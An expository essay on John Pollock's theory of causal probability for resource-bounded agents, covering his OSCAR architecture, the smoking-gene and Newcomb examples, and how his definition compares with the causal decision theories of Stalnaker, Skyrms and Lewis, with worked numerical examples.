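# John Pollock's "Causal Probability" and Rational Choice by Resource-Bounded Agents

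## The problem Pollock set out to solve

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. The usual advice is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and pick the action with the highest total. That leaves open which probability to use. John L. Pollock's *Causal Probability* (*Synthese*, 2002) defends the view that the agent should use a measure of how likely the outcome is to result from the action, which can differ from how likely the outcome is once we learn that the agent has acted.

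Pollock (1940–2009) was an American philosopher who spent most of his career at the University of Arizona and worked mainly on epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. Philosophers and AI researchers know him best for his work on defeasible reasoning, in which new information can defeat a justified conclusion.

### OSCAR and the agent with limits

Much of Pollock's later work went into OSCAR, a computer architecture for a generally intelligent rational agent, written in LISP. The OSCAR Project aimed to develop a general theory of rational cognition and to build an artificial agent (Pollock's word was "artilect") that would put the theory into practice. Hitchcock (1999), in *John L. Pollock's Theory of Rationality*, described Pollock as trying to build a person. Pollock thought the theory and the agent each depended on the other. A philosopher working without a computer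 can test a theory of rationality only on small examples, and often misjudges even those, while a program can work through large ones. An engineer needs an account of what a rational decision is before building a machine to make one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project* quotes a passage in which Pollock held that a theory of rationality must be implementable to be correct.

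OSCAR reasons defeasibly because agents face what Pollock, in *OSCAR: An Architecture for Generally Intelligent Agents*, called "pervasive ignorance". Someone who adopts a kitten knows a little about a few kittens and nothing about the rest, yet manages to choose one. Hardly any useful conclusions follow with certainty from what such an agent knows, so it has to accept conclusions that its evidence only makes probable and be ready to retract them. For example, if an object looks red, the agent has a reason to believe it is red. If a reliable colleague then reports that it isn't, the agent has a reason for the opposite conclusion, which Pollock calls rebutting defeat. Undercutting defeat occurs if the agent instead learns that a red lamp is shining on the object. The object's appearance is then no longer a reason to believe it is red, but the agent has no reason to think it is some other colour.

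The architecture also separates epistemic cognition, which concerns what to believe, from practical cognition, which concerns what to do. Practical cognition sets the questions and then works from the beliefs that epistemic cognition supplies. As Hitchcock reports the argument, using practical cognition alone would lead to a regress, because every practical decision rests on beliefs about the agent's situation. A decision about what to believe would therefore need prior beliefs, and so on. The practical half of OSCAR lagged behind the epistemic half. In the same paper on the architecture, Pollock described it as fully implemented, but the part that would weigh plans by their probable results was still under construction.

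An agent that acts in ignorance needs probabilities, and it needs a theory of choice that it could actually follow. Pollock, in *Thinking about Acting* (2006), set aside the question of what an ideal agent should do and asked what one should do "given that I am who I am, with all my actual cognitive limitations". The limits in question are those of a resource-bounded agent, one with limited knowledge, time and computing power. An example of Christopher Cherniak's, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, gives an idea of how soon they start to matter. Checking just 140 independent beliefs for consistency can mean going through about 1.4 × 10^42 cases, which would take a very fast supercomputer some 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls these cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The large number is 2^140, the number of ways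 of marking each belief true or false.)

Adam Morton, in a review of *Thinking about Acting*, takes the "should" in Pollock's question to be about how best to design agents with limited memory and calculating power. Giving advice to human beings is a different project, since they also make mistakes when they try to follow a complicated procedure.

### The classical formula and the smoking gene

The theory Pollock wanted to repair descends from Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, a working paper that goes over much of the same ground as the 2002 article, reduces their different formulations to one equation:

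EV(A) = Σ U(O) · PROB(O/A)

Here A is an action open to the agent, and EV(A) is its expected value. O is a possible outcome, and the outcomes must be listed so that exactly one of them will occur. U(O) is a number for how good or bad O would be. PROB(O/A) is the conditional probability of O given A, that is, how probable O is if the agent performs A. Σ means that the products for all the listed outcomes are added together. On the classical view, a rational agent performs an action whose expected value is at least as high as any alternative's.

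An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the formula uses conditional probability. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she may as well not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as settled independently of studying. PROB(pass/study) is higher than PROB(pass/don't study), so the formula favors studying, provided that the improved chance of passing is worth the effort.

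But a conditional probability can be high for reasons unrelated to what the action causes. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads on the next toss becomes more probable, though the first toss doesn't affect the second. Pollock's main example of the problem is about smoking. Suppose smoking is pleasant and harmless, but many people carry a gene that makes them want to smoke and separately disposes them to cancer. Smoking is then evidence that a person has the gene, and so evidence that they will get cancer, which is bad enough to far outweigh the pleasure of smoking.

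Some invented figures show how the formula goes wrong. Suppose 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers have the gene, and half of the people with the gene get cancer, while nobody without it does. The probability of cancer is then 0.4 given smoking and 0.1 given not smoking. If the pleasure of smoking is worth 10 and cancer −100, smoking has an expected value of 10 − 40 = −30, and abstaining has −10. According to the formula, then, the agent ought to abstain. But abstaining does not remove the gene. For a person who has it, the expected value is −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining; for a person who lacks it, the values are 10 and 0. Smoking is therefore better by 10 whether or not the agent has the gene. The formula goes wrong because it counts the higher cancer rate among smokers against smoking, even though smoking does not raise the agent's risk of cancer.

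Pollock credits the story to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In *Letter to David Lewis*, written in May 1972 and published as Stalnaker (1980), a man deciding whether to smoke thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a shared genetic disposition explains the link. Stalnaker's point was that a single rule should handle such mixed cases, where part of a correlation may be causal and part not. Pollock's version drops the possibility that smoking causes cancer, which makes it a cleaner counterexample because any weight the formula gives to cancer in comparing the two options is a mistake.

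The formula may not forbid smoking in Pollock's version of the case, where the gene works through a desire to smoke. Someone who notices the desire already has evidence of the gene, and lighting the cigarette may add no more. Among people who feel the desire, smokers and abstainers might get cancer equally often, in which case the formula permits smoking. Stalnaker seems to have seen the need to rule this out, since he specified that, if the genetic explanation is true, the man has no independent way to find out whether he has the relevant disposition. Pollock's short version needs a similar condition.

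### Newcomb's problem

The smoking story belongs to a family of cases that goes back to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this.

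| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick said only that one has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, without giving a figure for its accuracy. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) sets the accuracy at 90 per cent for the sake of calculation. Counting value in dollars, the classical formula then gives $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

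According to evidential decision theory, this calculation is the right one because an action's outcomes should be weighted by their ordinary probability conditional on the action. The best argument for the theory is that people who take one box mostly leave with a million dollars, while people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. If the point of a theory of choice is to do well, it is awkward to defend one whose followers predictably do worse.

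Causal decision theory holds that an agent should choose an action only for what it would bring about, not for what it is merely evidence for. The million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does can change that, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would count the evidence an act provides as a reason for doing it, because the agent would be changing the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same. He also accepted the uncomfortable consequence that an agent who has taken both boxes should bet against finding the million. When critics point out that people who take one box end up richer, causal theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrational people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may well be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, so that the predictor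 detects it. Taking both boxes is still the better act once the prediction has been made.

This example may not persuade either side, because each relies on a consideration that the other already knows about and discounts. Pollock conceded that Newcomb's problem "commands conflicting intuitions" and rested his case on the smoking gene, which he found clearer. The two cases have the same structure. In both, an act that is worse in itself is correlated with a good state of affairs that it does nothing to bring about. Abstaining from smoking is a sign of good genes, just as taking one box is a sign that the box is full. Someone who would smoke in the first case and take one box in the second therefore needs to explain the difference. Pollock returned to Newcomb's problem in a posthumous paper, *A Resource-Bounded Agent Addresses the Newcomb Problem* (2010), where he judged the standard arguments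 on both sides incomplete. He argued that considering how the predictor arrives at the forecast leads to a fuller argument, which supports a form of causal decision theory.

### Which probabilities, and what the 2002 paper promised

So far, PROB could have meant either subjective or objective probability. A subjective probability is an agent's degree of belief, so two people can assign different ones to the same event without either being wrong about the world. An objective probability is a feature of the world, and an agent may be ignorant of it or mistaken about it. Most decision theorists use the subjective kind. Pollock thought it made no sense for realistic agents, though the abstract of another of his papers, reproduced in his list of *Publications*, allows that it might at best suit ideal ones. He instead used nomic probability (from the Greek for "law"), which *The Theory of Nomic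 Probability* (Pollock 1992) describes as the kind that figures in statistical laws of nature. Morton glosses it as the strength of the law-like connection between two attributes, such as having a certain gene and developing cancer. It applies primarily to kinds of thing, and an agent has to infer the probability for a particular case. Morton also doubts that the break with subjective probability is as complete as Pollock wished. Morton suggests that the number a person assigns to the nomic probability of an A being a B is essentially that person's subjective probability that a randomly chosen A will be a B.

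*Causal Probability* brings these concerns together, though its abstract doesn't mention limited agents. The abstract discusses decision theory in general and the examples growing out of Newcomb's problem that have convinced many people it needs some kind of causal probability. The interest in resource-bounded agents comes from Pollock's related work, above all *Thinking about Acting*, which has a chapter on causal probability, and *Rational Decision-Making in Resource-Bounded Agents*, in which he sought a theory that one could implement under realistic constraints. But according to the MaRDI portal's review of *Causal Probability*, the paper's next-to-last section discusses how to compute causal probabilities and proposes defeasible estimates for an agent that does not know their values.

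In the abstract, Pollock promises a definition related to that of Brian Skyrms, an earlier causal decision theorist, with two changes. Pollock would use objective probabilities where Skyrms used subjective ones, and would not take causal dependence as primitive, meaning a concept the theory uses without defining. The second change is more ambitious. A person can easily say that the smoker should ignore the gene because smoking does not cause it, but a designer who wants a machine to draw that distinction has to tell it how to recognise causal dependence. Pollock proposed to do without that instruction and rely on the order of events in time.

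## How Pollock defines causal probability

Pollock works out what an action might lead to by starting with the possible states of the world just before it, inserting the action at the time it would occur, and tracing the resulting changes forward. The action changes only the probabilities of later events. The formulas below come from the 2003 working paper, where Pollock sketches the theory and refers readers to the 2002 article for its full defence and the proofs of its theorems.

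### An idea from the frame problem

AI researchers already had a use for this picture. A program that plans to move a block has to work out where the block will be, that it will still be red, and that the other blocks will stay where they are. Early programs needed a separate axiom for each thing that stayed the same. In complicated situations, these outnumbered the axioms about change, and the programs used most of their resources proving that things had not changed. The frame problem is how to reason efficiently about what an action doesn't change.

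In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, Pollock defends a defeasible rule for assuming that things stay as they are unless there is a reason to think otherwise, but he grants that the rule isn't enough. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott had shown why in 1986, with an example known as the Yale shooting problem. A loaded gun is pointing at Jones, and someone is about to pull the trigger. The rule gives us a reason to expect the gun to stay loaded until then, and an equally good reason to expect Jones to stay alive afterwards. These expectations can't both be right, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one to the other, although anyone can see that Jones will die.

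The usual solution, first suggested by Yoav Shoham, is to apply the rule chronologically. Nothing that would unload the gun happens before the trigger is pulled, so we conclude that it is still loaded. When we then consider whether Jones survives, the gun has already fired, and we no longer have a reason to expect him to stay alive.

Henry Kautz found a case where the same procedure goes wrong. In Pollock's version, a driver returns to an empty parking space and knows that the car was stolen at one of two times. If we apply the rule in temporal order, we conclude that the car was still there at the earlier time and so must have been stolen at the later one, which is absurd. Pollock replies that temporal order should settle a conflict only when the conflict comes from a causal connection, as it does in the gun example. On his account, people reasoning about causal mechanisms think of the world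 as "unfolding" in time, and expect a change only when something that has already happened forces it.

These solutions assume deterministic laws, under which the same initial conditions always lead to the same outcome. Causal probability applies the procedure to probabilistic laws. When we calculate an action's effects, we must not treat the action itself as evidence about what came before it. Other evidence can still change our beliefs about the past. For example, the driver who finds the space empty may well revise some beliefs about what happened that afternoon.

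### Building up the formula

Pollock begins with a deterministic world. Let A be pulling the trigger, O Jones's death, and B the earlier condition that the gun is loaded, in working order and pointing at Jones. A and B, together with the laws of nature, guarantee O. If B is the only earlier condition that would guarantee O in this way, and we are unsure whether it holds, the probability that O will result from A is PROB(B). If several earlier conditions would each be enough, it is the probability that at least one of them holds.

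Causal probability already differs from ordinary conditional probability in this example. Calculating PROB(O/A) would use PROB(B/A), the probability that the gun is loaded given that someone pulls the trigger. Suppose that most people who pull a trigger indoors have first made sure that the gun is empty. The fact that someone has pulled the trigger is then evidence that the gun wasn't loaded. But pulling the trigger doesn't unload the gun, and other people's checking doesn't make it safer for an agent who hasn't checked, so that agent needs to use PROB(B) instead.

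In an indeterministic world, B may make O only probable. If O can result from A only when B holds, O's causal probability is PROB(B) · PROB(O/A & B). If there is a 0.3 chance that the gun is loaded and a 0.9 chance that a loaded gun fires and kills, the causal probability of death is 0.27. If O could result under any of several mutually exclusive conditions, we calculate this product for each condition and add the results.

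That leaves the question of which earlier facts to include. The definition includes them all. Take every particular state of affairs dated no later than the action, along with the negation of each. A world-state is a maximal selection from this list that is consistent with A under the laws of nature, which means that we could not add another item without contradicting the rest, the laws or the action. If W stands for a world-state, then

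C-PROB_A(O) = Σ PROB(W) · PROB(O/A & W)

where the sum runs over all the world-states. Realistically there are infinitely many, and the sum becomes an integral, but Pollock uses the finite version for simplicity. Ordinary conditional probability can be broken down in the same way:

PROB(O/A) = Σ PROB(W/A) · PROB(O/A & W)

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the world-states. PROB(W/A) is the probability of the earlier state once we learn of the action, and PROB(W) is its probability regardless of the action. To get a causal decision theory, Pollock replaces PROB(O/A) with C-PROB_A(O) in the formula for expected value. The definition does not use the word "cause". For a machine to apply it, a designer would have to supply dates, laws and probabilities.

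The dates are easy to assign only because Pollock assumes that an action takes no time. Every state of affairs can then be sorted by whether it comes before or after a single instant. States at that instant count as earlier, so the definition requires that an action never affects anything at the moment it occurs. Colliding billiard balls seem to be a counterexample, because the collision seems to change their motion at once. Pollock answers that the balls cannot be moving towards and away from each other at the same time. Their new motion occupies an interval that begins immediately after the collision and excludes the instant of the collision.

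Real actions take time. Suppose someone drives for an hour to a meeting and picks up a nail in a tyre halfway. The puncture is partly a result of the first half of the drive, so it doesn't belong among the fixed earlier facts. It also affects the second half, so we can't treat it simply as an outcome of the finished action. A state of affairs that begins before an instantaneous action and continues after it is easier to handle, because we can split it into an earlier and a later part. Pollock calls the extension to actions with duration "extremely complicated" and leaves it to the 2002 article. The simpler formula still works when the dates of the action, the relevant earlier facts and the outcome don't overlap.

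### Shadows and backgrounds

Nobody could list everything in a complete world-state, let alone assign a probability to every such state. But most of what a world-state contains is irrelevant to the outcome, so Pollock defines two further notions to exclude it.

A shadow is a minimal set of earlier facts that settles how probable the action makes the outcome. More exactly, a set S of earlier facts is a shadow, for a given action A and outcome O, if it meets these conditions:

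- S is consistent with A under the laws of nature.
- Adding further facts to S, from any world-state that contains it, never changes the probability of O given A.
- No smaller part of S meets the condition about adding facts.

The condition about adding facts covers partial additions as well as complete ones. This is necessary when, for example, someone in a world-state has swallowed both a poison and its antidote. Adding both facts at once might leave the chance of survival unchanged, which would make them look irrelevant. Adding the poison alone would change it, so the definition keeps both facts.

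Shadows can overlap, so we can't simply add their probabilities. Suppose that flipping a switch lights a lamp if the mains supply is on or the backup battery is charged. The mains supply is enough by itself, so "the mains is on" is one shadow. "The battery is charged" is another, and "the mains is off and the battery is flat" is the last. If the mains is on with probability 0.9 and the battery is charged with probability 0.5, adding the probabilities of the two shadows in which the lamp lights gives 1.4, which cannot be a probability.

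Pollock therefore collects every fact that occurs in any shadow, and defines a background as a maximal selection from this shorter list that is consistent with the action. The lamp has four backgrounds, one for each combination of mains and battery, and no two can both be true. If the mains and the battery are independent, the backgrounds in which the lamp lights have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, which add up to 0.95.

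Theorem 1 then allows us to replace world-states by backgrounds. Writing B for a background,

C-PROB_A(O) = Σ PROB(B) · PROB(O/A & B)

Every world-state W contains a shadow that fixes the probability of O given A. It also contains a background B, which includes that shadow and perhaps a few other facts. Adding facts to a shadow doesn't change the probability of O given A, so B gives O the same probability as W does. We can therefore group world-states by background. Within each group, the probability of O is a common factor, and the probabilities of the world-states add up to the probability of the background. This last step assumes that the action is possible however the background is filled in, which will matter below.

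### The smoking gene with numbers

In the smoking case, Pollock supposes that the gene is the only earlier fact that affects the probability of cancer. Whether the agent's parents had the gene is also statistically relevant, but only as evidence about the agent's own genes, so it makes no difference once we know whether the agent has the gene. There are therefore only two backgrounds, having the gene (G) and lacking it.

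Pollock gives no figures, so these are invented. Sixty per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have the gene, which is a fifth of the population overall. Half of those with the gene get cancer, as do 5 per cent of those without it, whether or not they smoke. Smoking always gives pleasure worth 1, and cancer is worth −100.

The ordinary conditional probability of cancer given smoking is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. The probability given abstaining is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095. The causal probability weights the gene by its frequency in the whole population, so it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14 for both actions.

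| | Ordinary probability of cancer | Expected value | Causal probability of cancer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.32 | −31 | 0.14 | −13 |
| Abstain | 0.095 | −9.5 | 0.14 | −14 |

Using causal probabilities changes the advice from abstaining to smoking. The expected value of smoking is higher by exactly the value of the pleasure, however common the gene is. If the agent notices a craving for cigarettes, and this evidence raises the probability of the gene from 0.2 to 0.6, both expected values fall, to −31 for smoking and −32 for abstaining, so the agent still has no reason to abstain.

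### When the past rules the action out

A gap in the definition lets the causal probabilities of O and not-O add up to less than one. This happens when some earlier world-states rule A out. The sum includes only world-states consistent with A, because PROB(O/A & W) has no ordinary value if A and W cannot both be true. Each included world-state keeps its original weight, PROB(W), with no adjustment for those left out, so the weights add up to less than one.

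Nothing in the 2003 text prevents this. Pollock asserts in it that C-PROB satisfies the probability calculus and that one of the backgrounds must hold as a matter of natural law. The MaRDI portal's review of his 2002 article describes the definition as a weighted average over the backgrounds consistent with the action. In a true average the weights would sum to one, but the review gives no formula for them. Pollock doesn't work through the difficulty in the 2003 paper, so the calculations that follow extend his theory.

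One of Pollock's own examples illustrates the gap. Someone offers you $10 to wiggle your left index finger ten minutes from now, or $100 to wiggle the right one, which is paralysed and may not recover by then. Suppose the chance of recovery is 5 per cent. Continued paralysis is inconsistent with wiggling the finger, so the remaining world-states have a total weight of 0.05. Under the definition, wiggling the right finger is therefore worth $5, and you should choose the left. But Pollock uses the example to complain that under decision theory, including its causal version, you should choose the right finger even when recovery is improbable. The complaint makes sense only if the weights sum to one.

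The formula in Theorem 1 does give the result Pollock expected. If you wiggle the right finger you get $100, whatever else is true, so no earlier fact is relevant. The only background is then an empty description, which has probability one, so the formula values wiggling the right finger at $100. Theorem 1 is meant to show that the two formulas always agree, but here they differ by $95. The proof fails at the step about adding up world-states, because most ways of filling in the empty background leave the finger paralysed.

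Under determinism this problem affects every action, because a complete earlier state, together with the laws, either guarantees that a person will smoke or rules it out. The invented figures imply that 20 per cent of the population smokes, so the world-states consistent with smoking have a total weight of 0.2, of which 0.12 goes to states with the gene and 0.08 to states without it. The causal probability of cancer from smoking is then 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.064, and that of no cancer is 0.136. For abstaining, the figures are 0.076 and 0.724. Smoking still has the higher total value, −6.2 compared with −7.6 for abstaining, but only by luck. Adding 100 to the value of every outcome should not affect the choice, but here it reverses the ranking, with totals of 13.8 for smoking and 72.4 for abstaining.

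Dividing every weight by the total makes the weights sum to one, but it turns the theory into evidential decision theory, which tells the agent to abstain. For smoking, 0.064 divided by 0.2 is 0.32, the ordinary conditional probability. The two match because, if the past settles everything, the earlier states consistent with smoking are exactly those that guarantee it, so rescaling their weights amounts to conditioning on the fact that the agent smokes.

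Later in the same paper, Pollock proposes that we evaluate an attempt at an action on the condition that the agent is able to try it. An air force planning a raid, for example, has to allow for the possibility that the enemy will destroy its aircraft on the ground, leaving it unable to try. This reason is unrelated to determinism, and in a deterministic world the proposal does not close the gap in the weights without making the theory evidential again. If "able to try" means that the past does not rule the attempt out, the weights sum to one, but only those who will try are able to, so the theory is evidential. In a more everyday sense, many people are able to smoke and never will. Conditioning on that ability includes these people, but their world-states still exclude smoking, so the weights again sum to less than one.

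A better repair may be to treat the formula with backgrounds as the definition and drop the one with world-states. This keeps the figure of 0.14 for cancer as long as the facts that bear on cancer leave open whether the person smokes. Under strict determinism, they may not. If the laws fix who gets cancer, they fix it from conditions at every earlier time, and conditions in the remote past may well settle who smokes too. Shadows can contain facts of any date, so the backgrounds would include these remote facts. Pollock could admit only facts about the person's body at the time of the choice, but he would then need a principled reason for stopping there. He also can't easily set deterministic worlds aside, because the derivation of the formula starts from one.

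Determinism causes problems for other causal decision theories too. Arif Ahmed has constructed cases in which an agent who is confident of determinism bets on what the past was like. In one, the agent must choose between two bets on the proposition that the past has determined the agent to take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 pays $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. With the past held fixed, Bet 1 is better by $9 in either case, so standard causal theories recommend it. Yet everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1, and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. In defense of causal decision theory, Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson argue that the agent should disregard some of the counterfactual possibilities in such cases because they are irrelevant to deliberation.

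Pollock's definition recommends Bet 2. No world-state consistent with taking Bet 1 makes the proposition true, so the sum omits the possibility of winning $10. Many people would count this verdict in Pollock's favor, but it results from the same exclusion of world-states that makes the weights fall short in the smoking case.

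## Where Pollock parts from other decision theorists

Several versions of causal decision theory already existed when Pollock wrote. According to all of them, the smoker should smoke and the agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes. Pollock accepted those verdicts but objected to the concepts and probabilities that other theorists used to reach them.

### The earlier causal theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the first version to Stalnaker's 1972 letter. Stalnaker suggested replacing the probability of a state given an act with the probability of a conditional sentence:

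EV(A) = Σ P(A > S) · U(A & S)

P is the agent's degree of belief. S ranges over possible states of the world, exactly one of which obtains, and A > S means that if the agent did A, S would obtain. Stalnaker counts the conditional as true if S obtains in the world most like ours among those where the agent does A. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice doesn't change the earlier forecast, so the probability that the forecast would have been "one box" if the agent took one box equals the probability that it was "one box". The same holds if the agent takes both. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978. They argued that using ordinary conditional probabilities measures how welcome the news of an act would be, while using probabilities of conditionals measures how well the act serves the agent's goals.

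The formula can misvalue bets on chance events. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow (2024) describes a $100 bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If the toss is a matter of chance, it may be false that the coin would land heads and also false that it would land tails. Both conditionals then have probability zero, so the formula gives the bet an expected value of zero, although anyone who takes it loses at least $99.

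Skyrms's theory does without these conditionals. Let K be a full specification of the relevant factors that the agent cannot influence, and C a specification of factors that the agent may influence. Then

EV(A) = Σ_K P(K) Σ_C P(C/K & A) · U(C & K & A)

The inner sum gives the value of the act if K is true, and the outer sum averages these over all the K's. Skyrms avoided conditionals because they are ambiguous. For example, someone facing the two boxes could naturally think, "If I took only one, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would be there." On that reading, Stalnaker's formula recommends taking one box.

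David Lewis used a simpler-looking sum:

EV(A) = Σ P(K) · U(K & A)

Here each K is a dependency hypothesis, which specifies as fully as possible how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does now. In the smoking example with a gene that a fifth of people carry, there are two such hypotheses: the chance of cancer would be 0.5 whether or not the agent smoked, or it would be 0.05 either way. An agent who gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 arrives at 0.14, as Pollock does. Lewis wrote the hypotheses as sets of conditionals about chances, which avoids the trouble with the coin because the coin would have a definite chance of landing heads even if there is no fact about how it would land.

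Gallow proves that Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas agree under certain assumptions, chiefly that each K, together with the act, settles the chances of the outcomes. Howard Sobel and James Joyce later generalised the approach with an imaging function, a rule that spreads each possible world's probability over worlds where the agent performs the act. The rule preserves all the probability, including that of worlds whose past ruled out the act. Pollock's world-state formula omits those worlds, so its weights can add up to less than one.

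### Pollock's version of Skyrms's sum

Pollock describes his theory as having the same logical form as Skyrms's. If we put his definition of causal probability into the formula for expected value and group the terms by world-state, we get

EV(A) = Σ_W PROB(W) Σ_O PROB(O/A & W) · U(O)

World-states replace the K's, and outcomes replace the C's. Pollock assigns value only to the outcome, but this makes no difference if the description of the outcome includes everything the agent values.

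Pollock's account still differs from Skyrms's in two ways. Pollock's W covers everything up to the time of the act, whereas Skyrms's K covers what the agent cannot influence. Pollock also uses nomic probability (PROB) where Skyrms uses degrees of belief (P).

### Dates instead of influence

An agent using Skyrms's formula must already know which facts it can influence. Pollock instead sorts facts by date, which a robot with a clock and good records could do. His approach may also appeal to philosophers who distrust causation because nobody has defined it in observable terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them want a noncausal principle that still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Pollock's definition comes close, but it relies on laws of nature, which these philosophers may distrust almost as much.

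Dates are enough because holding the past fixed can remove a correlation that comes from a common cause. In the smoking case, fixing the past fixes the gene, and the correlation between smoking and cancer disappears. More generally, suppose that two things are correlated only if one affects the other or they have a common cause, and that causes always precede their effects. Then any correlation between an act and a later outcome that remains once we fix the whole past must come from the act's influence on the outcome.

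This matters in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the two isolated players are psychological twins and one chooses an hour after the other. Each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Pollock's definition does not hold the later choice fixed, because it comes after the first player's act.

Suppose that half of all such pairs have a cooperative temperament. Members of those pairs cooperate 90 per cent of the time, and members of the other pairs 10 per cent, with each player choosing independently given the pair's temperament. If the first player cooperates, the ordinary probability that the twin will too is 0.82. The causal probability is 0.5 whatever the first player does, because the temperament was there beforehand. So on Pollock's theory, as on Skyrms's, the first player should refuse to cooperate.

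The theories would give different results if the choices remained correlated given the entire past, even though neither affected the other. Pollock's formula would then treat the twin's cooperation as partly a result of the first player's.

Skyrms's approach also has an advantage when the common cause is unknown. Someone who learns from a good experiment that smoking doesn't cause cancer can count cancer among the factors beyond their influence, even if they have never heard of the gene. Pollock's formula can't use that knowledge directly, because it depends on the earlier facts that make cancer more or less likely.

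The most obvious problem with relying on dates is that some causes may come after their effects. Price and Weslake, in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, treat it as a puzzle that causes "typically" precede their effects, whereas Pollock's theory assumes the usual order. Huw Price has argued elsewhere that some correlations in quantum mechanics involve backward causation.

Suppose that choosing one box sent a signal into the past, so that the opaque box held the million nine times in ten if the agent chose it alone and was empty nine times in ten if the agent chose both. Skyrms could count the contents as something the agent influences, and would recommend one box. Pollock's formula would still hold the contents fixed and recommend both, which is a mistake by the standards of causal decision theory. How much this matters depends on what the theory is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia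 of Philosophy, decision theory should cover all possible problems, including unrealistic ones, but a robot designer could probably accept the mistake.

Simultaneous causes raise a similar problem, since Pollock counts states at the instant of the act as earlier than the act. Suppose that flipping a switch has a 0.9 chance of closing a circuit at that instant, that nothing else ever closes it, and that the agent flips the switch half the time. The circuit is then closed with probability 0.45, and Pollock's formula would use that figure as the chance that flipping the switch lights the lamp. The correct chance is 0.9. He could answer, as he did about colliding billiard balls, that the change begins immediately after the act, which seems right for real switches.

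### Whose probabilities

Pollock's dispute with Skyrms and Lewis over subjective probability is only about how probable each K is. In Skyrms's and Lewis's theories, the agent's opinions determine that probability, but each K combined with an act fixes objective chances for the outcomes. In the smoking example, all three accounts treat the cancer rates of 0.5 and 0.05 as objective. The disagreement is about the 0.2 probability of having the gene, which Skyrms would take from the agent's confidence and Pollock would derive from statistical facts.

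The probability of having the gene doesn't affect the decision whether to smoke, because smoking has the higher expected value regardless. But suppose a treatment halves the cancer risk for people with the gene and does nothing for anyone else. If cancer is worth −100, the treatment is worth 25 to someone with the gene. If the probability of having the gene is 0.2, the treatment's expected benefit is 5, so it is worth taking if it has a disutility of 4. An agent who for no good reason puts that probability at 0.1 will expect a benefit of only 2.5 and refuse. Refusing is rational under Skyrms's formula, given the agent's beliefs, but not under Pollock's.

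Pollock also objected more generally that subjective probability makes no sense for real agents. On his reading, the probability calculus assigns a probability of one to every necessary truth, but nobody is certain of every theorem of mathematics. In his abstract of *Problems for Bayesian Epistemology*, Pollock says the theory is useless for epistemology if it fits only ideal agents.

Pollock also argued that if degrees of justification were probabilities, we could not safely rely on ordinary arguments. We routinely draw a conclusion from several uncertain premises and expect it to be justified if they are. But a conclusion that follows from several premises can be less probable than any of them.

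Bayesians, who represent rational belief by degrees that obey the probability calculus, have replies to both objections. The calculus requires certainty only about the tautologies of whatever simple language they choose to model. Daniel Garber showed in 1983 how to represent ignorance of other logical truths. He treats the sentence "A entails B" as a unit without internal structure, so an agent can give it any probability. A separate constraint makes B certain given both A and that sentence. The agent can then be unsure whether the entailment holds and still know how to use it. This answers only part of the objection, because the modelled agent is still certain of every tautology in the simple language, and real people can fail to recognise some of those.

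In a deductively valid argument with several premises, the conclusion can be less probable than any of the premises, but its uncertainty (one minus its probability) is never greater than the sum of theirs. If two premises each have a probability of 0.95, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.9. With a hundred premises at 0.99 each, the uncertainties sum to 1, so the conclusion's probability could be as low as 0.

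Pollock preferred a weakest-link principle, on which an argument supports its conclusion as strongly as its weakest premise or inference, unless other arguments interfere. But if a hundred independent claims are each 99 per cent probable, the probability that they are all true is only about 37 per cent. Pollock can say that justification and probability are different things, but an agent deciding whether to bet on all hundred claims still needs to know that probability.

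Pollock's own account also has an awkward consequence. It relies on the statistical syllogism, by which a high probability that a G is an F gives us a defeasible reason to believe that a particular G is an F. Suppose a disease affects one man in 10,000 and a test for it is wrong once in a thousand times, for the sick and the healthy alike. About 91 per cent of men who test positive are healthy. By this rule, a positive result is a strong reason to believe that a man is healthy, even though it lowers the probability that he is healthy from 99.99 per cent to 91 per cent. Bayesians can distinguish evidence that leaves a claim probable from evidence that makes it more probable. But the objection does little to undermine causal probability, because Pollock and the Bayesians would both use 91 per cent when deciding whether to treat the man.

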